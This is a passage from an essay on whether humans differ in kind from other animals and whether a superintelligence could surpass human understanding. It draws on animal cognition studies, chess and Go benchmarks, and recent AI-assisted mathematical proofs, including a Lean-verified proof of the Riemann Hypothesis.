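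Schooling also seems to be one reason people picture numbers as evenly spaced, like the marks on a ruler. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that when Munduruku adults and children placed numbers along a line, they put the small ones further apart than the large ones.

The researchers disagreed about what the limitation was. According to American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?*, Pica thought the Munduruku had the same capacity as anyone else but lacked a counting system to use it with. He said Gordon believed the difference lay in the mind itself. Dehaene, who worked with Pica, thought this contrast was too stark and described counting as a tool the Munduruku had not invented.

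Later evidence mostly supports the idea that number words are a tool, though perhaps not one that everybody needs. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested twelve speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with twenty number words. The Awetý speakers did about as well as speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on nonverbal tasks with numbers up to twenty. The paper also summarizes a study by Pitt and colleagues of the Tsimane' in Bolivia, some of whom can count further than others. On harder matching tasks, those who could only count to about twenty seemed to start estimating roughly where their own number words ran out. The Tsimane' study is better evidence than a comparison between Boston and the Amazon, because everyone in it spoke the same language. But people who are good with numbers may also learn to count further, so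 the words needn't be the whole cause.

*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Aboriginal children in northern Australia whose languages had no words for large exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Melbourne children relied on language, while the Aboriginal children used spatial strategies, which suggests that different artifacts or habits can support the same ability.

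None of this indicates a difference in kind between peoples. A Pirahã adult who can't reproduce a set of eight hidden spools could do it with eight pebbles, or after learning to count, and the definition allows such help. But if we tested only the unaided adult and compared the score with a trained chimpanzee's, we would badly underestimate how far apart humans and chimpanzees are.

### Animals with symbols

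Animals can also get new abilities from symbols. In the 1990s Sally Boysen and Gary Berntson offered chimpanzees a choice between two dishes of candy, but gave them whichever dish they did *not* point to. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount, and so got the smaller one. They had learned what numerals mean, and when the experimenters replaced the candy with numerals, the chimpanzees pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. Numerals were apparently less tempting than candy, so the chimpanzees could act on what they already knew.

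Symbols seem to have helped with abstract relations too. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Boysen tested three chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens but had no language training. All three passed relational matching, and did as well as the language-trained Sarah. Clark and others have suggested how tokens could make this possible:

1. The chimpanzee learns to associate one token with any pair of identical things and another token with any pair of different things.
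2. When it later sees the pair AA, it thinks of the first token.
3. When it sees BB, it thinks of the first token again.
4. It now only has to match a token with a token, which is much easier than comparing two relations.

As with the square of numbers, a symbol turns a hard task into an easy one. This is a good explanation, but the tokens can't be necessary, because orangutans, a gorilla and crows have passed versions of the task without them. The tokens may also have helped in a simpler way, by drawing the chimpanzees' attention to sameness.

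A dolphin called Akeakamai went further with symbols than most animals. Trainers in Hawaii taught her a language of gestures, in which a sequence of three could tell her, for example, to take one object to another. When they first gave her sequences of four or five gestures that also specified where the objects were, she carried them out correctly without further training. She had also learned to press one of two paddles to report whether an object was in the tank. When the trainers asked her to take something to an object that wasn't there, she took it to the "No" paddle, which nobody had taught her to do. These results suggest that animals can learn more than the particular combinations they have practiced. But humans invented the gestures and the grammar, and Akeakamai mostly used them to follow instructions.

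Chimpanzees taught to use symbols still haven't matched humans, however. Ai, a chimpanzee in Japan, learned to use the numerals up to nine, but she had to learn each new one separately. Children eventually grasp how counting continues. No chimpanzee has shown that understanding, although Ai had numerals and expert teachers for many years.

According to Dehaene and colleagues, non-human primates given pencils never draw structured geometrical shapes, even after years of human contact. People scratched networks of parallel lines into ocher in South Africa 70,000 to 100,000 years ago, and *Homo erectus* carved a zigzag on a shell in Java about 540,000 years ago. Dehaene and colleagues think that drawing a zigzag takes a mental program with a repeated instruction, and that apes lack such programs.

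The claim that apes never do this is sweeping, and Congo, a London chimpanzee who made about 400 drawings and paintings in the 1950s, may be an exception. He often drew a fan of lines spreading out from one side, which is arguably a pattern, though repeatedly pulling a brush towards oneself produces roughly the same shape. Apes may also have no interest in drawing squares because they get no reward for it, although as far as we know nobody rewarded *Homo erectus* for the zigzag either. A more informative test would be to reward an ape for copying a zigzag or a square and then see whether it could continue a pattern it had never drawn.

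### A child on a desert island

The psychologist Gary Lupyan, commenting on *Darwin's mistake*, agreed that animals don't reason about roles and relations as educated people do. But he suggested that people are born with only quantitative advantages, such as being better at remembering, imitating, noticing what others are attending to, and learning sequences. He argued that external symbols, including language, then turn these into a difference in kind. If he is right, the gap between humans and other animals is real, but no single part of the brain accounts for it.

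Lupyan pointed out that people without the right words often perform more like animals. Children aged four and five could transfer a size pattern from three objects to new ones if an adult called the original objects "daddy," "mommy" and "baby," but tended to miss it otherwise. A patient known as LEW, who had great difficulty naming things after brain damage, did about as well as children of that age on tasks about relations, and he too improved when experimenters added meaningful labels. Even healthy adults often fail to notice analogies when surface details mislead them.

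Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy had taken this idea to its extreme in 2003. They imagined a child who survived alone on a desert island from birth, and suggested that the child's adult mind would not differ much from the minds of other great apes. In their view, people are born with a special ability to learn from others. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, summarize how this would work. From about the second year of life, children learn words to communicate. Later they begin to use the same words to direct their own attention, memory and reasoning.

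Penn and colleagues replied that the gap has a deeper cause than culture. They accept that normal human thinking depends on language, but they think children can learn language, and much else from other people, because their brains already represent roles and relations between relations. Their view is supported by the bonobo that learned a keyboard of symbols as early as a human child did but fell far behind.

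The desert island is also a slightly misleading test, because human culture is the work of groups. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who came together in new schools in the late 1970s, had no common language and developed one within a couple of decades. A single child would very likely not have done that. But chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years and have never produced anything like it.

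Somebody also had to invent the first tally, the first numeral and the first pencil without already having one, so the human advantage can't consist only of artifacts. It takes both a brain that can use symbols and symbols for it to use. This is compatible with Lupyan's view, which allows that inventing symbols may depend on the quantitative advantages people are born with. The people without number words had such a brain and could learn the symbols they lacked. Ai already had the symbols, but apparently lacked something in the brain that she couldn't make up for by learning.

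### Skills that no individual invents

Many researchers have thought that only humans have cumulative culture, meaning skills built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. No one person could invent a computer from scratch, or even a good pencil. Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can at least learn a skill that they don't invent by themselves.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues built a puzzle box for bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one to reach sugar water. Bees left with the box for as long as 24 days never opened it. The researchers couldn't train bees to do it without temporarily putting a reward after the first step. But when untrained bees shared the box with trained ones, about a third of them learned both steps, although they never got a reward for the first.

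Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open, put a ball in it and push it shut. In three months, none of them worked this out. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill from those two.

These results refute the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves. They don't show that animals build up such skills over generations. In both experiments, people invented the skill and taught it to the first animal, and no bee or chimpanzee added a third step. It's also possible that one chimpanzee in a thousand would have found the solution alone, or that these chimpanzees would have found it in three years.

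The biologists Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that human culture is distinctive in being open-ended, because there seems to be no limit to the kinds of thing it can include. Researchers had looked for the difference in cumulative change and accurate copying, but Morgan and Feldman concluded that both exist in other species. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes a piece of her colony's fungus when she leaves to found a new colony, and the fungus has changed over many generations of farming. But the ants' tradition only ever concerns the farming of fungus.

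Their explanation is that people can imagine long procedures with smaller procedures inside them. To make a stone axe with a handle, a person may have to make glue, which means first building a fire. If an animal can't plan a task within a task, its culture will eventually run out of things for it to learn. This link between culture and hierarchical thought would explain why a small difference in how deeply a species can nest its plans might have enormous effects after a few thousand generations.

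It is hard to show that human culture is open-ended, though, just as it is hard to show that nesting is unlimited. We have seen only a few thousand years of rapid cultural change, and every culture so far has dealt with things human minds can grasp, at least in parts. A chimpanzee that could think about chimpanzee traditions might also be unable to imagine a tradition that chimpanzees couldn't learn.

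### A person with an AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should compare AI with people who have all their tools, including AI, rather than with unaided people. They point out that our biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but technology has enormously increased our power over our surroundings. A system that easily beats an unaided person might have a much smaller advantage, or none, over a person who uses a similar system.

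This is a good correction to comparisons like the one between people and worms. Unlike worms, people can add to their mental abilities with tools, and have done so since the first tally. Anyone can buy a pocket calculator's abilities for a few dollars, so it would be silly to call it superhuman and conclude that it is above us.

However, a tool that does the whole task no longer extends its user. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 with a pencil still supplies every fact and takes every step. A calculator user chooses the problem and reads the answer, but could check it on paper. If an AI decides which calculations a company needs, does them and acts on the results, the person who switched it on has contributed almost nothing. Similarly, dogs regularly cross the Atlantic in a few hours, which no wolf could do, but they can do this because their owners take them on planes, not because they have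 become better at travel.

Even Clark and Chalmers's conditions would exclude some uses of AI. Otto's notebook contains only what he once learned and accepted. When an AI answers someone's new question, they have never considered the answer before, and a careful person won't trust it automatically. In this respect, consulting an AI is more like asking an expert than like remembering.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a person doesn't need to do the work to benefit from it or remain in charge. The owner of a shipping company, for example, may know nothing about engines. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about power than intelligence, and if people control what an AI does, its power belongs to them. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that people do control the AI, which those who compare us with worms or gorillas doubt. It also gives no reason to think that people would understand what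 the AI was doing.

An AI can also run a calculator, search a library or call on other AI systems, so if people may use everything available, the AI should be allowed to as well. The important question is then how much a person adds. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding when to trust which program. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move.

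## What AI systems show about thought beyond the human range

Machines play chess far better than people do, so chess lets us test two ideas behind the comparison with worms. One is that human intelligence covers so little of the scale that an improving machine would pass through it quickly. The other is that people could never follow the thinking of a machine that had surpassed them.

### How long machines took to pass us

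On Yudkowsky's scale, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. A machine that moved up this scale at a steady pace would take a long time to reach the village idiot but would pass Einstein very soon after. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared such a machine to a train that might not slow down at the human station.

The research group AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to cross the range of human performance in chess, Go and image recognition. The figures below come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and a summary of its work on image recognition (2020). The image test, ImageNet, involves sorting photographs into categories, some as similar as two breeds of terrier, so people do better after practice.

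| Task | Range | Time machines took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Human beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

In the two games, the human range turned out to be wide. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest that any person had reached. The rating system predicts that a player who is d points ahead will get this share of the points:

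expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. By the same formula, a beginner playing the record holder would be expected to score about one point in 160,000 games.

This counts against the simple prediction that machines will pass quickly through the human range at every task. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose claim is about the distance between brain designs. The range of human chess skill mostly reflects talent and practice within one design, and even the record holder was once a beginner with much the same brain.

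The time chess programs needed is also a poor measure of how far apart a beginner and a champion are. If computing power doubled every two years during those 49 years, it grew by a factor of about 24 million, and nothing in the two players' brains differs by that much. Programs also improved largely by searching more positions, which isn't how a beginner becomes a champion.

Machines have since crossed some ranges much faster. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, players have to work out the rules and goals of small game-like worlds without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* reported that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's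 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Eight months looks much more like Bostrom's train than 49 years does. But AI companies knew about the test and had good reason to work on it, and the difference between the two setups suggests that the score depends heavily on how the model receives information and what it can do with it. People can also solve the whole test, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine had gone beyond human ability.

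Models that do this well still make mistakes that people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. Google researchers compiled it starting from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

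Part of the drop to 86% comes from random errors adding up. A model that makes random errors 3% of the time will get five answers in a row right only about 86% of the time, and people make careless errors too. The concentration of errors in vision is more interesting, because it means there was no single moment when these models passed us. They may be well beyond people in algebra and still misread a picture that a child could describe, as we would expect of a "strange intelligence."

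### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find out whether it knew anything about chess that people didn't, and whether people could learn it. The journal PNAS published a later version in 2025. Their method went roughly like this:

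1. Look for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's neural network that go with particular choices of move. Treat each pattern as a possible concept.
2. Try to teach each concept to another AI player, and discard it if that player doesn't improve.
3. Discard any concept that adds nothing to what is already in human games.
4. For each remaining concept, find positions that illustrate it and turn them into puzzles.

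Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp."

Studying AlphaZero's moves in one position helped grandmasters find good moves in another, which we wouldn't expect if its ideas were too alien for humans to grasp. This gives some support to the view that no gap separates human intelligence from higher intelligence, especially because AlphaZero never imitated human players.

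This is still weak evidence, and Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced on similar puzzles without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. Learning that AlphaZero tends to play strange-looking moves might also have helped, even if the grandmasters didn't understand why the moves were good.

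A bigger problem is that the second step kept only concepts that another player could learn. That makes sense for teaching grandmasters, but if AlphaZero also had concepts that nobody could learn from a few examples, this step would have discarded many of them. The study can therefore show only that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows, not that they could learn all of it.

Top chess players have had strong programs to learn from for decades. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) examines 2.8 million decisions by elite players and suggests that AI has arguably enhanced human play instead of replacing it. But no grandmaster has caught up with the programs. A player can fully understand an idea and still be unable to check the millions of positions that show whether it works in a given position.

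### Proofs that people soon simplified

Mathematics is a better test than chess of whether people can follow a machine's reasoning, because a proof is supposed to contain the reasons for its conclusion, while a chess program only has to produce a move. This can now be tested on very hard problems. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether mathematics was about to be "solved," as many people have said of chess and Go.

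The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is one of the clearest cases of people keeping up with AI. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions, each about three variables. Researchers had long assumed that every method for solving it must get exponentially slower as the number of variables grows. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI disproved this in October 2026 and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

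Something similar happened with multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. If you double the width of the tables, the method that students learn takes eight times as many steps. The best method known before October took about 5.2 times as many (an exponent of about 2.37), and OpenAI's takes about 4.8 (an exponent of 9/4). Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since proved the 9/4 result independently. OpenAI then proved in November that no method can have a lower exponent. Many experts had expected the answer to be 2, so a machine corrected a common belief among specialists, who could still check its better method independently.

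It's hard to simplify a proof without understanding much of it. These researchers may have had help from AI models, as many mathematicians now do, but our definition of a difference in kind allows for help.

Some mathematicians are trying to make this kind of help routine. In October one of them, Terence Tao, posted a sketch of a proof that there are no Siegel zeros, which would be exceptions to a general form of the Riemann Hypothesis. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed an experiment in using AI to enhance human understanding of such arguments "rather than substitute for it."

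### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual formula for estimating them is too high by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Formally, it is the claim that the zeta function equals zero only on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

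On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A four-page note came with it but didn't contain the proof. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*).

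The organizations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran every file through Lean's checker, then ran a second, independently written checker over the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that neither checker found an error. So within two days people knew that the hypothesis was true, although no person had read the proof.

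Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said of the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last. The first, about an equation for frictionless fluids, already had a proof that people could read. The second, a new Navier–Stokes result, had a paper whose strategy was broadly clear but which still needed proper writing.

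People had made a fair amount of progress two weeks later. The overall strategy is now simple enough to outline. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, it has three stages:

1. Use a great deal of modern number theory to limit how far a certain weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value.
2. Show that if the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the count would break this limit.
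3. Use a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left of the line as well.

The last two stages use well-understood methods. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, where human accounts are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the crucial limit to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but, according to its abstract, does not derive one of the arithmetic bounds. So at the beginning of December, people could explain why the theorem follows from the first stage's result, but they could not explain why that result is true.

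### Long proofs and obscure ones

The length of the code does not by itself show that the proof is beyond human understanding. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. That proof is about as long, at more than thirteen million lines according to Fukui. Yet specialists have understood a proof of the theorem since 1995, when Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published theirs in two papers that filled one issue of a journal.

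The Riemann proof has been shortened too. Five days after its release, someone posted a rewrite that Fukui reports is about 150 times shorter than the original. At about 76,000 lines of code, it is still much too long to read like an ordinary paper. But if people and programs can cut that much in five days, the original was clearly longer than it needed to be.

Alpöge had also made a prose version longer on purpose. He mentioned more than 250,000 pages in his note but later called this figure a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The real text is about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary.

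Bad writing may also explain some of the trouble with other machine proofs. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI released 372 results in 719 files without properly crediting the ideas in them. A supervisor who received a proof like that from a student would ask for a better draft rather than conclude that the student belonged to a higher class of intelligence.

People who can read the paper may still not understand the proof that the computer checked, though. Torres describes an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Someone could study the written proof and still not know why the Lean proof works.

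Long before current AI systems, mathematicians had produced proofs that nobody could fully survey. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. According to Fukui, no referee ever read all of it. The proof took a community to produce, but that community's intelligence didn't differ in kind from its members'.

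In some cases there may not be much to understand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that if you color every whole number from 1 to 7,825 either red or blue, some three numbers of the same color must satisfy a² + b² = c². If you stop at 7,824, you can avoid this. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Nobody can give a neat reason why the limit is 7,825, and perhaps there isn't one. If so, a superintelligence couldn't give one either, though it would check the cases faster.

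We also know that some fairly short theorems have shortest proofs that are far too long for a person to read in a lifetime. If a computer could calculate, from the length of a statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could decide whether any given statement had a proof by trying everything up to that length. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for mathematics in general, so the shortest proofs of some theorems must be longer than any limit a computer could calculate in this way.

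Some proofs that are too long for any person are also too long for any particular machine, however large, so even a superintelligence could not work through all of them. A machine with more time and memory gets further than a person, and a bigger machine gets further still. That is a difference of degree, unless understanding a long proof requires holding more of it in mind at once than a person ever could, and writing it down can't make up for the shortfall.

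De Toffoli and Duede would probably say that this discussion starts from the wrong idea of a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that mathematicians value proofs because they don't have to take anyone's word for them. In principle, each mathematician can check the argument alone and see why the result holds. Someone who accepts the Riemann Hypothesis because a computer checked it is relying on a report, even if the report is very trustworthy.

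This is a fair description of what is missing, but the theorem is still proved. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, while most people can't check Wiles's argument. The more useful part of their point is that knowing a theorem is true is different from understanding it. So far, machines have been much faster at showing mathematicians that theorems are true than at helping them understand those theorems.

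### Following a result and finding it

These proofs may be unrepresentative of superhuman thought for several reasons, so they may not show that such thought is open to us.

Claude learned mathematics from human work and used human tools to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof adapts an approach that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem. Alpöge chose the direction, but he says "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching further ahead than any person could.

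If Zador is right, the proof shows a machine doing more of what people already do. He also says he isn't a mathematician, and it's too early to be sure what is new in a proof that nobody has fully understood. Either way, a machine that had learned from us might well think in ways we could follow, while a superintelligence with a different history might not. AlphaZero, which had no human teachers, is some evidence against this worry, but it worked on a small board with rules that people invented.

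Proof also makes machine thinking unusually easy to check. Each step of a formal proof must follow fixed rules, so a person with a pencil could check any single step. The Lean community would never see an insight that a machine couldn't put in that form. It would also be hard to notice an idea that people couldn't conceive of at all, because these systems mostly work on questions people have asked, and nobody has a list of important questions that no person could understand. For example, mathematicians had wanted to know for more than 160 years whether the Riemann Hypothesis was true.

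Finally, following a result is much easier than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check this in a few minutes. Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays." So if people eventually understand every step of the Riemann proof, that won't show they could have found it.

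According to Zador, Tao thought in October 2026 that the problem was still out of reach for AI and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared about five weeks later. Tao was one of the people best placed to judge what AI could do, and he was wrong by decades. But his mistake was about timing. He expected people to contribute to further progress eventually, and nobody has shown that mathematicians would have failed to find a proof given a few more centuries.

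The mathematician Kit Yates thinks the proof may be a "Move 37" for mathematics (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some commentators took it for a mistake at first, but professionals later came to see its point. The other cases are roughly similar, in that a machine finds something that surprises the experts, who then work out why it is good.

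People may not always have time to work through a proof themselves. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. AI models can evidently both read and write mathematics faster than people can.

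If one team of mathematicians needed two weeks to digest each of the 372 results that Huiberts describes, it would need about 14 years to get through a collection that OpenAI released in a month. Even if every result in it were well within human understanding, people could end up understanding a smaller share of mathematics each year.

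## Whether the gap between animals and humans predicts another above us

So far no AI system has given a clear example of something that people could never understand. People who expect a gap above us therefore rely mostly on the gap below. No chimpanzee understands what people are up to, they say, and a superintelligence would be at least that far beyond us, so we wouldn't understand what it was up to either. This is an argument by analogy, and it is easier to judge with its premises written out:

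1. Humans have some capacity that other animals lack altogether.
2. They have it because they are more intelligent than other animals.
3. A superintelligence would exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed other animals.
4. An increase of that size brings a new capacity wherever on the scale it starts.
5. So a superintelligence would have some capacity that humans lack altogether.

Anyone who thinks that humans and apes differ only in degree will reject the first premise. The third assumes that we can compare distances between minds, but any such comparison depends heavily on how we weight different tasks. The fourth matters most, because without it a superintelligence might be far better than us at everything and still have no capacity that we lack.

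The choice of animal also changes the claim. Several changes in the layout of nervous systems seem to separate us from worms, but at most one of them separates us from chimpanzees. If a machine were to us as we are to worms, there would be several gaps above us. Most people who mention worms probably just mean "very far above." The claim is easier to defend if the comparison is with chimpanzees, because it then needs only one gap.

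### Three times as many neurons

The case for a second gap starts from how little the brain seems to have changed. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" gave our ancestors a great leap in cognitive ability. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Yet there are eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do with forests. In a short 2009 essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes our dominance to our brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth.

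A machine could be scaled up by much more than another factor of three. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A computer can be as big as a warehouse, and its components work about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Carlsmith concludes that human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit. This seems right, at least for differences of degree. If tripling the number of neurons produced a new kind of mind, it would be a little surprising for a much larger increase to produce nothing new.

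Supporters of a second gap also explain why we can't say what the new capacity would be. Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values* that chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships, and that we may be equally unable to imagine the life of a radically enhanced human. Agar (2012) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* that someone who understands a way of reasoning can carry it out, at least slowly and with mistakes. For example, a person who understands the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem could write out its main steps. So if people lacked a way of reasoning, they couldn't properly describe it.

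So the fact that nobody can name anything that only a superintelligence could do is poor evidence for either side.

However, people can sometimes describe a power that they lack. In 1939 Turing described a machine with an "oracle" that answers questions no ordinary machine can always answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, or expects to, but we can easily understand what one would do. We can also wonder what we are unable to think about, which no chimpanzee has ever done as far as we know, but that doesn't mean our thinking has no limits.

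A thought experiment tests how confident we are that people are universal learners. Suppose you are in a simulated universe with unlimited resources, eternal youth and a copy of everything people have ever written. You can invite anyone who is no smarter than you to join you. The being who runs the simulation says that there is a way out, that it isn't deliberately hidden, and that a superintelligence would find it after trying a few thousand obvious ideas. If people are universal learners, you should be sure of getting out eventually, but many of us would be less sure.

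One proposed solution is to have children and wait, for millions of years if necessary, until someone clever enough to find the exit is born. That might work, but only by changing the brains involved, and the claim about universal learners is about brains like ours. The thought experiment also assumes the point in dispute, that an exit could be obvious to a superintelligence and forever invisible to us.

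### The first species to cross the line

Another argument for room above us is that we were the first species to start a technological civilization. If doing so requires a certain level of intelligence, and evolution raises intelligence slowly, the first species to reach that level would start building when it was only just clever enough. Bostrom, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, infers that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization." Others compare us to the first amphibian that crawled up a beach to catch insects, or to a dinosaur whose small wings helped it jump slightly further. Their descendants became much better at living on land and at flying.

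The timing fits this only loosely. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people started farming only about 12,000 years ago, so for 96% of our history we built nothing like a civilization. People in several parts of the world then took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A change in climate explains that better than a change in brains, so people may have been intelligent enough to farm long before they had the opportunity.

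But 300,000 years is a short time in evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. At that average rate, they would grow by only about 12% in 300,000 years. If brain size is a rough guide to ability, we can't be very far above the minimum, even if people were ready for farming from the beginning.

This is a good argument that minds could be much better than ours, but not that there is a second gap. The first birds probably flew badly, and an albatross can cross an ocean, but the albatross only has more of a capacity that the first birds already had. People who deny a gap above us can accept that we are the stupidest possible universal learners and still hold that no learner could be more universal than we are. But the ancestors of birds had crossed an earlier threshold when they left the water, so one such change doesn't rule out another.

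### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on them, summarizes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. In one of Bostrom's examples, an emulation (a computer copy of a brain) runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, four years of human work would take about three and a half hours. The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind.

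A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, as people do in a company or a field of science. It is best at tasks that can be split into parts. Adding more minds or organizing them better can improve it.

Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for a system that can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than us. He explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it.

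Only the third form suggests a new kind of mind. Even then, something we can't do in practice might still be possible for us with enough time or help. People born unable to recognize faces often learn to recognize friends by their voices, hair or way of walking. We might similarly find a way around lacking a talent that a machine had, or we might not.

Humanity already has the collective form to some extent, so it would be useful to know how much numbers can make up for quality. In the discussion below the reading guide, one participant used four lists of significant advances to measure scientific progress, and reports that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so on this measure the extra scientists added almost nothing to the rate of advances.

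Others in the discussion reply that the easy discoveries came first. One of them worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the earliest experiments, researchers put a flake on a surface and attached a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment required two sheets with a layer of another material between them, all extremely clean and precisely positioned. The lists of great advances may also be misleading, because people who compile them are likely to pick a similar number from each period, however many there were. So the lists are only weak evidence that large groups are a poor substitute for better minds.

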